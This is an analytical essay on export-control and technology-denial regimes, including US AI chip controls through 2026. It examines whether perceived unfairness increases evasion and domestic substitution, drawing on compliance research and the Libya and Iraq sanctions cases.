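# Perceived illegitimacy, evasion and domestic substitution under technology denial regimes

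## Technology denial regimes and why they are called unjust

A technology denial regime is a standing arrangement by which one or more states withhold a technology from chosen countries or users. The states that control the technology, or a necessary part of it, are called supplier states, and the state they refuse is called the target state. Governments have run such regimes for uranium enrichment equipment, long-range rockets, machine tools and, since 2022, the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. A regime is most effective where the supply chain contains a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls access to the product.

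Critics have long called technology denial unfair, and they often predict that people who think a rule unjust will smuggle around it, look away while others smuggle, or hurry to build what they cannot buy. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, written for the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, Arindam Goswami warns that regimes which prove unjust may lose international support. Yet Goswami lists only three conditions for successful denial: tight control of the supply chain by several cooperating countries, a target that cannot easily adapt, and a lack of alternative partners. Whether fairness should be added to these conditions is an open question.

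Perceived legitimacy is the belief among those affected by a rule that its makers had the right to make it and that it is fair enough to deserve compliance. A regime can meet only one of these conditions. Its legitimacy shortfall is how far its acceptance falls below the level needed for willing compliance.

### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was the Western embargo of the Cold War, founded in 1949 to limit military-related transfers to Communist countries. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and all of NATO except Iceland. The National Academies describe three categories of controlled goods: munitions, nuclear energy and "dual use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. CoCom had no treaty basis, and its members decided by consensus. The Congressional Research Service's *Military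 Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* notes that any member, most likely the United States, could therefore veto another member's export. In November 1993 the members agreed that an East–West embargo was no longer appropriate, according to the history published by the Wassenaar Arrangement, and CoCom ceased to exist on 31 March 1994.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. According to Goswami, India used plutonium from a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes. The NSG now has 48 participating governments, including China and Russia but not India. It keeps two lists of controlled goods. The first covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, which a non-nuclear-weapon state can buy only if it accepts international inspection of all its nuclear activities.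 The second, added in 1992, covers dual-use goods that could contribute significantly to a weapons programme. Each government applies the group's guidelines through its own law.

In 1987 the G7 countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which has since grown to 35 members. Members chiefly withhold complete rockets and drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The MTCR guidelines set a "strong presumption of denial" for these exports regardless of their intended use, so it covers space launchers as well as ballistic missiles. Members may never export factories for making these rockets and drones.

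CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. It had 42 members when the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) described it as a voluntary forum for exchanging information about exports. Russia belongs to it, and has used the consensus rule to block additions to the control list. (A further body, the Australia Group, deals with chemical and biological weapons.)

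The newer regimes differ from CoCom in ways relevant to fairness. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* notes that they operate publicly, admit a wider group of states and do not target specific countries. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) write that export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve shared security aims, whereas trade sanctions target one state to change its behaviour. They argue that the spread of controls aimed at particular countries damages the standing of export controls in general, including those on weapons of mass destruction.

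### American controls on AI chips, 2022–2026

The American chip controls are not part of any of these regimes. A single government writes them, through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports. They name their targets, as CoCom did. They are also extraterritorial, binding firms and goods in other countries, including some chips made there with American technology.

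The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule controlled advanced computing chips, semiconductor manufacturing items and supercomputer uses, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The official aim was to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips that were critical for military advantage.

In the second round, on 17 October 2023, BIS stopped using interconnect speed (the rate at which chips exchange data) as a measure and adopted performance density (roughly, computing power for a given chip area), which brought weaker chips under control. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing goods through intermediaries, according to *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), a law-firm summary on Mondaq.

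In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the "AI Diffusion Rule", which would have extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to every country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 exempt partners, including Australia and the United Kingdom. Many other countries could have expected approval up to a national cap, and the most sensitive would have faced a presumption of denial. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration announced in May 2025, before the rule came into use, that it would not enforce it, amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

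Policy on sales to China itself then changed repeatedly. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built a weaker model, the H20, to comply with the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the trade. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the United States. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. The Federal Register text limited those shipments to half the volume of the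 same product sold for use in the United States.

The latest rule closes a different route, remote access, in which companies rent computing power from chips in another country instead of importing the chips. Chinese companies had been doing this lawfully in Southeast Asia. The rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, which took place on 19 November 2026. Press accounts disagree about when the rule begins. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, and most newspapers reported it on 16 November, the day BIS filed the text for public inspection.

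It has two main parts. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence for all advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there, meaning that goods sold lawfully to a third country are passed on to the target state. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt from this second requirement if the supplier files reports. The same document formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

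### The grounds of complaint

Critics of these regimes make several distinct complaints, and a regime may deserve some of them and not others.

The oldest complaint is that excluded states had no say. Bromley and Maletta write that India and Mexico were at first sceptical of the multilateral regimes because they feared the regimes were preventing transfers of advanced technology. Both later sought and won membership of one or more. India joined the MTCR in 2016 even though membership gives no entitlement to anyone's technology, which suggests that membership had some value apart from access. One possible benefit, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, is that joining may help to legitimise a country's existing long-range missiles in the eyes of other members. China joined the NSG in 2004, but its applications to the other three regimes stalled over members' concerns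 about its proliferation record, and its interest in joining then declined.

Members also keep the technology they deny to others. Governments in the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War blocs, denounced CoCom as "technological imperialism" meant to preserve Western industrial and strategic supremacy. The NSG rejects a similar complaint, replying that participants must give the same assurances as everyone else when they import, and that almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside international inspection. This is a fair answer to the charge of favouritism in licensing. It is a weaker answer to a country that objects to the underlying division between nuclear and non-nuclear-weapon states, since the demand for inspection of all nuclear activities applies to non-nuclear-weapon states, while five recognised nuclear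 powers are members of the group.

Allies have complained as loudly as targets about a separate problem, the unequal treatment of like cases. European members of CoCom objected that the United States delayed French exports while American corporations made sales through their European subsidiaries. In a later example, the United States decided in July 2020 to treat certain large drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive items under the MTCR, in part, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, to sell more of them. The November 2026 rule is open to the same objection, because a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor needs a licence for chips that an American-owned one next door can receive without it. BIS would presumably answer that it can supervise American companies more easily.

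Critics also doubt that export controls always serve their stated purpose. Bromley and Maletta object that the Trump administration has used them as leverage in trade negotiations with China. The revenue shares on the H20 and H200 raise the same doubt, because a payment to the US Treasury does not reduce a chip's military usefulness. A defender could say that the volume limits and customer screening address the military risk, and that the payment is a side issue. Other governments have made similar complaints about China, arguing that it failed to explain its recent controls on critical minerals adequately and that their scope may be out of proportion to any security aim.

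The last complaint is that the rules change abruptly. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Six weeks later it suspended the measure, "in the wake of" trade talks with China, according to *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) made the change official. The remote-access rule drew a sharper protest from lawyers. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new position a significant policy shift. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's current claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals "contestable".

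WilmerHale also questions whether BIS had the authority to make the rule. BIS had pressed Congress for a law extending its powers to remote access, and it issued the rule even though Congress did not pass one. A data-centre operator deciding how seriously to take a new obligation may care more about that than about any general argument over justice between nations.

### Whose judgement matters

"Seen as unjust" does not specify who holds that view. Four audiences can affect how well a denial regime works, each by very different means.

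The target's government has the most options. It can fund indigenization, which means building a domestic substitute for a technology it would otherwise import. It can organise evasion, which means obtaining the denied technology, or the use of it, by breaking the rule or by a route the rule was meant to close. Soviet intelligence did this on a large scale, setting up sham companies in the West to buy restricted equipment. A government with a chokepoint of its own can also retaliate, as China has done with critical minerals.

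The public in the target country acts more slowly. Consumers can accept or reject domestic products that are worse or more expensive, and engineers can join a national programme or emigrate. Public anger probably matters little to a smuggling ring, but it could matter a good deal to a substitution programme that needs ten years of funding before it produces anything useful.

Third-country governments control the territory through which diverted goods pass. They can inspect cargo, prosecute traders and share information, or assign their customs officers to other work. Some enforce controls they had no obligation to adopt. When Russia vetoed additions to the Wassenaar list, a growing number of states and the European Union put the proposed controls into their own law, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. That looks like willing compliance, although these governments also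 had their own reasons to keep such goods from Russia. In its November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department relies more openly on pressure. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American control system. According to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*, it has not published its reasons for naming each of the Southeast Asian states. Liu Han-Wei, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told CNA that the legal duties fall on companies but that the rule raises expectations of governments, each of which will decide for itself how to respond. The threat suggests that Washington is not counting on these governments to cooperate willingly, but it does not prove that the controls lack legitimacy, since widely accepted laws also carry penalties.

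The firms and traders that handle the goods can investigate their customers thoroughly, do the minimum the law requires, or sell without asking questions. The new rule is meant to discourage the last option by presuming that an exporter knows of a violation if a foreign data centre will not supply enough information to verify compliance. Companies can also oppose a rule openly, through lobbying and public comment, as they did with the Diffusion Rule. Whether firms and traders consider a rule fair is the hardest to infer, because a sale made on principle by someone who resents the rule looks the same as one made for money.

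### The claim as a chain

According to the argument that unjust denial defeats itself, some feature of a regime, such as exclusion from rule-making or a doubtful purpose, leads people in third countries, allied states, trading firms and the target state to judge it illegitimate. Third-country governments then put less effort into enforcement. Allies that control other parts of the supply chain resist rules that reach into their territory, or comply reluctantly. Traders become more willing to break the rules or let others break them, so diversion grows. The target state starts its domestic programme earlier, funds it more heavily and sticks with it longer, and its companies become more willing to buy the results. Eventually, evasion and domestic substitutes together meet enough of the target's need that controlling the chokepoint no longer gives leverage.

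For the argument to hold, that end must come sooner than it would under a regime the same audiences accepted as fair. This condition is hard to meet because denial makes the withheld goods scarce, and scarcity rewards smugglers and builders of substitutes whatever they think of the rule. At each link, resentment has to add something to what the incentive alone would produce.

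## Telling resentment of a rule apart from the incentive to break it

If every government signed a treaty withholding advanced chips from one country, and people in that country thought the treaty fair, its companies would still pay extra for any chips that got through. Local chip designers would also find new customers and investors because their foreign competitors would be gone. Since even a rule seen as fair would lead to some evasion and domestic substitution, a rise in smuggling after an unpopular control does not prove that perceived illegitimacy caused the increase.

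A stricter export control offends more people and also makes smuggling more profitable. When BIS extended its chip licence requirement to dozens more countries in 2023, more governments had reason to resent the rule, and more traders could sell chips at a premium. The most resented controls might therefore be followed by the most smuggling even if resentment had no effect, a problem statisticians call confounding. Causation can also run backwards, since a trader who already profits from smuggling has a good reason to decide that the rule is unjust.

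Motives for obeying a rule are as hard to identify as motives for breaking it. A broker who turns down an illegal order may respect the rule, fear prison or think the price too low.

### Two accounts of why people obey

International lawyers have long been interested in this problem because states often follow rules that nobody enforces. In *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988), Franck found it surprising that nations obey international law at all, given how little coercive authority backs it, and hoped that the reasons would help explain voluntary compliance in general.

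In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), Hurd separates three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that one ought to obey. Hurd calls only the last legitimacy, whether or not an outsider would consider the rule just. People who hold this belief have absorbed the rule into their idea of their own interests. They obey out of habit, and breaking the rule brings "psychic costs", Hurd's term for the thought and discomfort involved.

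People may comply with a rule out of fear, self-interest or a belief that it is legitimate, and each motive should produce different behavior. When people comply out of fear, Hurd expects heavy spending on surveillance and poor compliance whenever the enforcer isn't watching. When they comply out of self-interest, they should stop as soon as something else benefits them more. When they believe the rule is legitimate, they should keep complying despite some lapses in monitoring and some temptation to break it. Hurd adds that the motives rarely occur in pure form.

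A supplier state has practical reasons to want compliance based on legitimacy. Hurd cites the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who thought legitimacy most useful to organisations that depend on enthusiasm, discretion and careful judgement. Export control depends on all three. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot open every crate, so it relies on foreign customs officers to choose the right ones to inspect and on sales managers to notice when a customer's explanation makes no sense, and both can do this badly without breaking any law.

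The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people accept an authority when they think its procedures are fair, even if a decision goes against them. His theory of procedural justice is the best-known account of where legitimacy comes from. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* (Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, 2018) lists six things Tyler says people look for: a chance to state their case, consistent treatment, impartiality, decisions based on accurate information, a way to correct mistakes, and respect. Some complaints about denial regimes fit this list closely, notably that excluded states have no say and that like cases are treated unequally.

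By contrast, the legal scholar Hyde argued in the *Wisconsin Law Review* in 1983 that habit, fear of sanctions and a belief that compliance serves one's interest are enough to explain obedience. All the studies Hyde could find showed a weak link, or none, between belief in legitimacy and behaviour. Hyde wanted scholars to drop the concept of legitimacy and study people's "rational grounds for action" instead.

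*What Moves Joe Driver?* (Hertogh, 2015) summarises two surveys in which Tyler asked people in Chicago about six everyday offences, including speeding, littering, petty shoplifting and drunk driving. People who felt obliged to obey the authorities, and who supported them, reported breaking these laws less often, even after Tyler allowed for other motives. The perceived risk of punishment made no significant difference. In a later lecture, *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, Tyler called deterrence costly and minimally effective, and recommended that authorities appeal to people's values.

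Hurd argues that self-interest needs evidence as much as legitimacy does, because anyone can invent a self-interested motive for any act after the event. That is a fair point about method, but the profit from smuggling chips is already plain, and anyone who believes that resentment adds to the motive still has to show how much.

### Tests on people and firms

The Chicago surveys relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, which Tyler later called the work's biggest limitation. Hertogh was able to check how people had behaved. In 2011 the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines drew a sample of people it had recently fined, and 1,182 of them, about 17 per cent of those invited, completed a survey. The setting oddly resembles the chip controls, in that the government had raised fines sharply and many drivers suspected it cared more about revenue than road safety.

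Tyler's findings held up well for self-reported compliance. Drivers who felt a duty to obey the law, supported the police or thought the traffic laws legitimate all reported more willingness to follow the rules, while the perceived chance of being caught made no difference. Hertogh then looked up how many tickets 461 of the drivers had received over the previous year. Support for the police and belief in the traffic laws did not predict the number of tickets. Only a general sense of duty to obey the law did, and not among drivers with seven or more tickets. Even that result is uncertain, because the tickets came before the survey and may have shaped the answers. People who drive a lot also collect more tickets, whatever they think of the law.

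A theory about individuals, such as private motorists, may not apply to trading companies. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) thought it could, because case studies of regulated firms described many managers whose commitment to comply had weakened after they felt unfairly treated. These cases show that managers talk this way, but not what the same managers would have done under a regulator they admired.

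Rorie and colleagues tested the idea more systematically. They asked several thousand American professionals with environmental duties to read short invented scenarios about a manager. In some, the manager broke the law by ignoring a regulator's order, mislabelling hazardous waste, or releasing a toxic substance into a waterway at far above the legal limit. A computer randomly varied details such as whether the firm was losing money or had fired someone for a similar act. Respondents then estimated the chance that they would do the same. In 38 per cent of the lawbreaking scenarios, they put it at 10 per cent or more.

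In a study by Rorie and colleagues, people who believed they should obey a law even when it conflicts with their own sense of right were less willing to ignore a regulator's order. The belief made no detectable difference to their willingness to mislabel waste or release toxins. The researchers suggest that legitimacy matters mainly when a firm is dealing directly with a regulator. If they are right, BIS's perceived legitimacy should matter more to a data-centre operator answering its questions than to a broker who has never met an American official.

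That conclusion rests on thin evidence. Only about 12 per cent of the people the researchers could reach took part, and each type of offence had about 200 usable responses for some thirty explanatory variables. The researchers also measured attitudes to the law rather than assigning them at random, so people who respect the law may differ from others in ways the survey missed.

In both the Dutch and American results, a general sense of duty to obey the law had some connection with behaviour or intentions, while opinions of the particular law had little. Dutch drivers' views of traffic law did not predict their tickets, and American managers' views on the adequacy of the law covering an offence did not predict their willingness to commit it. Adequacy is only a rough stand-in for legitimacy. Still, this pattern counts against the claim that unjust controls breed smuggling, which depends on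 people judging one rule at a time. It also suggests that a Malaysian trader might take a chip control more seriously once it became Malaysian law, because few people feel a general duty to obey a foreign government's regulations.

*Nurturing regulatory compliance* (Murphy, Tyler and Curtis, 2009) reports a more hopeful finding for supplier states. In surveys on taxation, social security and law enforcement, fair procedure was more strongly associated with compliance among people who questioned the law's legitimacy than among those who accepted it. A company that thinks the chip controls are wrong might therefore still respond to a licensing office that hears its case and answers consistently. Surveys of this kind cannot show whether fair treatment produces compliance or whether compliant people receive, or remember, fairer treatment.

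Experiments can establish the direction of causation, and they have given less support to the theory that believing an institution's procedures are fair makes people see it as more legitimate. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice*, an experiment of this kind on Americans' views of the Supreme Court, reports no evidence of that effect.

The experiment closest to technology denial concerns sanctions. In July 2022 the European Union was fining Poland €1 million a day in a dispute over the independence of its judges. Toshkov, Mazepus and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcement and public opinion*, randomly assigned 1,200 Polish adults to read a short account of the dispute, either alone or with one of five additional arguments, among them that the procedure had been fair and that it had been unfair. Participants then answered four questions, on a seven-point scale, about whether the sanctions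 were justified, whether they personally supported the sanctions, and whether Poland should obey and pay.

People who read no extra argument scored 4.4 on average. The argument that the procedure was unfair lowered the score by 0.08 of a point and the argument that it was fair lowered it by 0.05, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error allows for a real fall of about 0.4 from the unfairness argument. Prior loyalties mattered far more. People who felt European as well as Polish and valued the rule of law scored about two points higher than the rest. Among people inclined to oppose the sanctions, 74 per cent found the unfairness argument credible, compared with 33 per cent of those inclined to accept them. Only the information that most Poles support independent courts seemed to raise the score, by 0.39 among people who had understood the text.

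Toshkov and colleagues warn that perceptions of unfairness may still matter to legitimacy, because a few sentences can do little to change minds about a famous dispute. They also measured opinions, not actions. Their result still bears on whether a regime's faults affect how people judge it. If Chinese citizens judge American controls mainly by national loyalty, they will resent a fair denial about as much as an unfair one. Resentment could then be strong without explaining why one control provokes more substitution than another.

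### A trader's decision rule

A simple calculation shows when a trader's opinion of a rule could change what the trader does. Hurd notes that a person who weighs only costs and benefits will compare the gain from an act with the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Adding a term for conscience gives this rule. Ship the goods if

(1 − p)m > pF + c

where m is the profit margin on the shipment, p the chance of being caught, F the penalty, and c the cost to the trader of breaking a rule he or she accepts. The left side is the profit the trader can expect, allowing for the chance of losing the shipment. A trader who thinks the rule illegitimate has a c of zero. It could even be negative, if defying the rule gives the trader some satisfaction.

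All the figures below are illustrative and do not come from any real case. The penalty is $1 million throughout.

| Margin (m) | Chance of capture (p) | Expected profit, (1 − p)m | Expected penalty, pF | c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 10% | $135,000 | $100,000 | $35,000 |
| $500,000 | 10% | $450,000 | $100,000 | $350,000 |
| $150,000 | 5% | $142,500 | $50,000 | $92,500 |
| $500,000 | 5% | $475,000 | $50,000 | $425,000 |

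With a 10 per cent chance of capture and a margin of $150,000, a trader gives up the deal if breaking the rule feels worse than losing $35,000. Many people might feel that way about a rule they respect. At a margin of $500,000, breaking the rule would have to feel worse than losing $350,000 for the same trader to give up the deal. At margins below about $111,000, the penalty alone would deter even a trader with no scruples. A trader whose scruples are worth $35,000 will therefore behave differently from an unscrupulous one only when the margin is between about $111,000 and $150,000.

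Legitimacy can matter when smuggling is only slightly profitable. Denial pushes trade out of that range by making chips scarcer, which raises the margin. Enforcement can also substitute for legitimacy at the lower margin, where raising the chance of capture from 10 to just over 13 per cent would deter even a trader with no scruples. At the higher margin, the supplier state would have to raise that chance to a third.

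The calculation treats the trader as indifferent to risk and ignores the legal business that a firm would lose if caught, which makes the true penalty much higher for a large distributor than for a shell company. It also assumes that enough money would overcome any trader's conscience. Hurd would object that someone who has absorbed a rule does not weigh it against money, and some traders surely would refuse at any price. But a smuggling network needs only a few willing traders, and because new brokers can easily set up in business, refusals mostly send the work elsewhere. Widespread acceptance of the rule would have more effect where smugglers depend on a few established firms, such as server makers or banks, that they cannot easily replace.

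Officials' opinions may therefore matter more than traders'. The lower half of the table shows what happens if customs officers lose interest in a rule and the chance of capture halves. At a margin of $150,000, the conscience needed to stop the shipment rises from $35,000 to $92,500, even though no trader's views have changed. Hertogh reports something similar among Dutch police, who were reluctant to write expensive tickets for minor offences because they feared losing the public's respect. A legitimacy shortfall could thus increase smuggling by weakening enforcement, even if every smuggler cared only about money.

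### Three comparisons that could isolate the effect

Asking people for their motives will not settle whether they broke a rule out of resentment or for gain. A smuggler may claim to have acted on principle because it helps in court, and a target state's officials will call a control unjust whatever they privately think. Hurd considers five ways of detecting legitimacy, including rates of compliance, stated reasons and the excuses people make when they break a rule, and finds none conclusive. Comparing cases is more likely to separate the two motives, provided that the incentive to evade stays roughly constant while legitimacy or access changes.

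The ideal test would compare two controls that create the same shortage and carry the same risks for smugglers, where people accept one and resent the other. If legitimacy matters, evasion should be greater under the resented control. Smugglers should also charge less for the same risk, because they don't need compensation for a bad conscience. In the illustrative case above, traders with scruples worth $35,000 would want a margin of at least $150,000 under a rule they accepted, but only about $111,000 under one they did not.

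Comparable cases are hard to find. A control that many governments accept usually has many governments enforcing it, which leaves the target with fewer alternative suppliers and smugglers with fewer safe routes. Low evasion might then result from wide membership and have little to do with whether people think the rule is fair. A large industrial country can also pay more for smuggled goods and has more engineers to replace them, so comparing China with a small, poor state would reveal very little about the effect of perceived fairness. Black-market prices are hard to interpret too, since they rise with demand as well as with risk.

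Following a single regime over time removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between regimes. Opinion might turn against a control after a court ruling, a diplomatic campaign or the exposure of a false justification, while its text and penalties stay the same. If evasion then rises quickly, especially among governments and firms that had little to gain from it before, loss of legitimacy is a plausible cause.

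Compliance can also decline over time without any loss of legitimacy, as smugglers learn routes, buyers find new suppliers, and governments tire of the expense of enforcement. Hurd later applied the idea to the United Nations sanctions on Libya, and a review published by the Carnegie Council objected that the sanctions might have ended through the natural attrition that economic sanctions suffer, even without Libya's arguments about their legitimacy. Timing helps to distinguish fatigue, which should build gradually, from a loss of legitimacy, which can be sudden. An event that changes opinion may also change interests. A government that stops enforcing a control after a diplomatic campaign may have been persuaded, or may have received a better trade offer.

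When a supplier state lifts its denial, the shortage ends and the target has less reason to build a substitute. A target that continues anyway, as China did when it discouraged purchases of chips that Washington had permitted, may be acting on resentment. Comparing substitution before and after access returns is attractive because it removes the incentive that is otherwise confounded with resentment.

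Restoring access does not remove every incentive to substitute domestic products. A half-built factory may be worth finishing even if nobody would start it today, and by the time access returns, domestic firms have workers, political allies and a strong interest in keeping foreign rivals out. The target may also expect the supplier to cut it off again. Suppose a company faces a one-in-five chance each year of a cut-off that would cost it $100 million. It could sensibly pay up to $20 million extra a year for a domestic supply, even if it felt no resentment. Washington's reversals over Nvidia's H20 chip give Chinese buyers a reason to expect further cut-offs.

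Distrust of a supplier's reliability is easy to mistake for a belief that its rule is illegitimate, but the two call for different remedies. A buyer who fears another cut-off should respond to guarantees that the supplier cannot easily withdraw, such as long contracts or stockpiles on the buyer's own soil. If the buyer instead objects to the supplier's right to decide at all, it would keep developing domestic substitutes even with those guarantees.

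## When other governments stop enforcing sanctions

Between November 1993 and April 1999, governments that had obeyed the United Nations sanctions on Libya began to defy them openly, although the text of the sanctions did not change. Because opinion shifted while the rule stayed the same, this is close to a comparison over time that could separate the effects of legitimacy and incentives. Those effects are much harder to separate in Iraq, which was under UN sanctions from 1990 to 2003, because the neighbours' profits grew as support for the sanctions faded.

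### Libya and the flight ban

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The United States and Britain blamed two Libyan agents and demanded that Libya hand them over for trial. *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (Hurd 2005) describes how the two governments, with France, held back their first UN Security Council resolution until January 1992, when Cuba and Yemen had left the Council, so that the vote would be unanimous.

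Libya did not comply, and in March 1992 the Council banned flights to and from the country, banned arms sales and asked governments to cut the size of Libyan embassies. In November 1993 it froze some Libyan assets abroad and stopped transfers of oil technology, the measure that most resembles a technology denial regime. It did not restrict oil sales. Crude oil made up 85 per cent of Libya's exports, and Italy, Spain, Germany and France were buying it.

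For several years most governments complied, including some that might have been expected to resist, such as Egypt and Iran. Hurd thinks they did so partly because the Council had followed its own procedures. But the measures also cost other countries little, and the United States and Britain were willing to pressure reluctant governments, so the early compliance doesn't establish whether governments saw the sanctions as legitimate.

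Libya argued that the Council had betrayed its own principles by punishing a country before any court had heard the evidence, but it did not deny the Council's authority. The Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty on attacks against aircraft, allows a state to prosecute suspects itself instead of extraditing them, and Libya took that argument to the International Court of Justice. In December 1994 it bought full-page newspaper advertisements proposing that a Scottish court try the two suspects in The Hague. The Americans and British called the idea a "nonstarter". Every four months, when the Council reviewed the sanctions, Libya submitted a report on the lack of due process, the damage the sanctions had done and the respected people who had recently criticised the policy.

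Defiance of the sanctions on Libya began on a small scale. Libya flew pilgrims to Mecca in 1995, a few planes flew from Tripoli to Egypt in 1996, and in 1997 the US State Department accused Niger and Nigeria of unauthorised flights. In February 1998 the International Court of Justice ruled, over American and British objections, that it could hear Libya's case. Four months later, leaders of the Organization of African Unity (OAU) met in Ouagadougou and decided to stop complying with the sanctions.

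Dorda (1998) sent the OAU leaders' decision to the Security Council on Libya's behalf in *Letter dated 10 June 1998 from the Permanent Representative*. The decision covered both sanctions resolutions, not only the flight ban. OAU members would ignore the resolutions from September unless the United States and Britain agreed by July to a trial in a neutral country. They would ignore them immediately for religious duties, humanitarian emergencies and OAU business. The leaders cited the court's ruling and three provisions of the UN Charter, including one requiring parties to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on it. Besides these procedural objections, they cited the human and economic losses of Libya and other African peoples.

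In September, planes from Sudan, Chad, Niger, Mali and the Central African Republic flew into Tripoli for the anniversary of the Libyan revolution, and one from the Gambia followed a few days later. The sponsors had already given way on 24 August, when they told the UN Secretary-General they would accept a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands, an arrangement much like the one they had refused in 1994. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions.

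Hurd found no evidence that the flights carried prohibited goods in any significant quantity, so smuggling profits cannot explain them. The governments involved also publicized what they were doing, presumably because they expected others to accept their reasons. Libya did secretly smuggle goods through cooperative foreign companies, but Hurd does not report that this smuggling grew as the sanctions lost support. This limits what we can learn about export controls from the case, because the defiance that legitimacy seems to explain brought Libya almost nothing it was forbidden to buy.

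Besides profit, governments may break sanctions in return for financial help. The Gambia reportedly sent its flight to thank Libya for paying The Gambia's overdue UN contributions. Libya reportedly paid Malawi's dues as well, and in early 1999 Malawi backed Libya against American and British "intransigence". Hurd mentions no payments to the other five governments that sent planes in September, though such favours are easy to hide.

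Most of the African governments were small, undemocratic and inclined to side with Libya anyway, and Hurd does not claim that they acted out of conscience. Libya's legal arguments gave them a respectable excuse, which reduced the diplomatic penalty for doing what they already wanted to do. In the trader's calculation set out earlier, this lowers the penalty F and leaves the conscience term c unchanged. The governments did not have to believe Libya's case, as long as the countries able to punish them found it hard to rebut.

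Disapproval alone had not led OAU members to stop enforcing the sanctions. In June 1993 the OAU urged the Council to lift the embargo, according to MEES's *OAU Summit Calls For Lifting Of Sanctions Against Libya* (1993), but its members mostly kept complying for years afterwards. By the summer of 1998 they could cite a court ruling, and a joint decision meant none of them had to defy the Council alone.

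Fatigue with the sanctions seems to explain the scattered flights of 1995 to 1997, but it does not seem to explain the jump in 1998. That jump followed the court ruling and the OAU decision closely enough that they probably caused it. Hurd accepts that the growing difficulty of holding the coalition together forced the compromise, but argues that Libya's campaign increased that difficulty.

The threat of flights in defiance of the sanctions may have changed American and British policy, but the September flights themselves cannot have, because they came after the August letter. *UN Lockerbie sanctions against Libya crumble* (2015), a post on a blog about the case, credits the OAU's resolution, along with similar ones from the Arab League and other bodies, with forcing the two governments to yield ten weeks later. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, recalled realising that the sanctions would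 lose all legitimacy unless someone found a way forward. Yet the sponsors also got the trial they had wanted, under Scottish law, more than six years after imposing the sanctions. A loss of legitimacy seems to have hastened the end of the sanctions, but by then they had produced much of the result their sponsors wanted.

### Iraq and its neighbours

The Security Council cut off nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and more than 150 countries supported the embargo. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, Iraq's output per person fell from $2,304 in 1989 to $495 in 1995. From December 1996, the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil and spend the money on approved civilian goods. Chronic malnutrition fell from 32 per cent in 1996 to just over 20 per cent in 1999.

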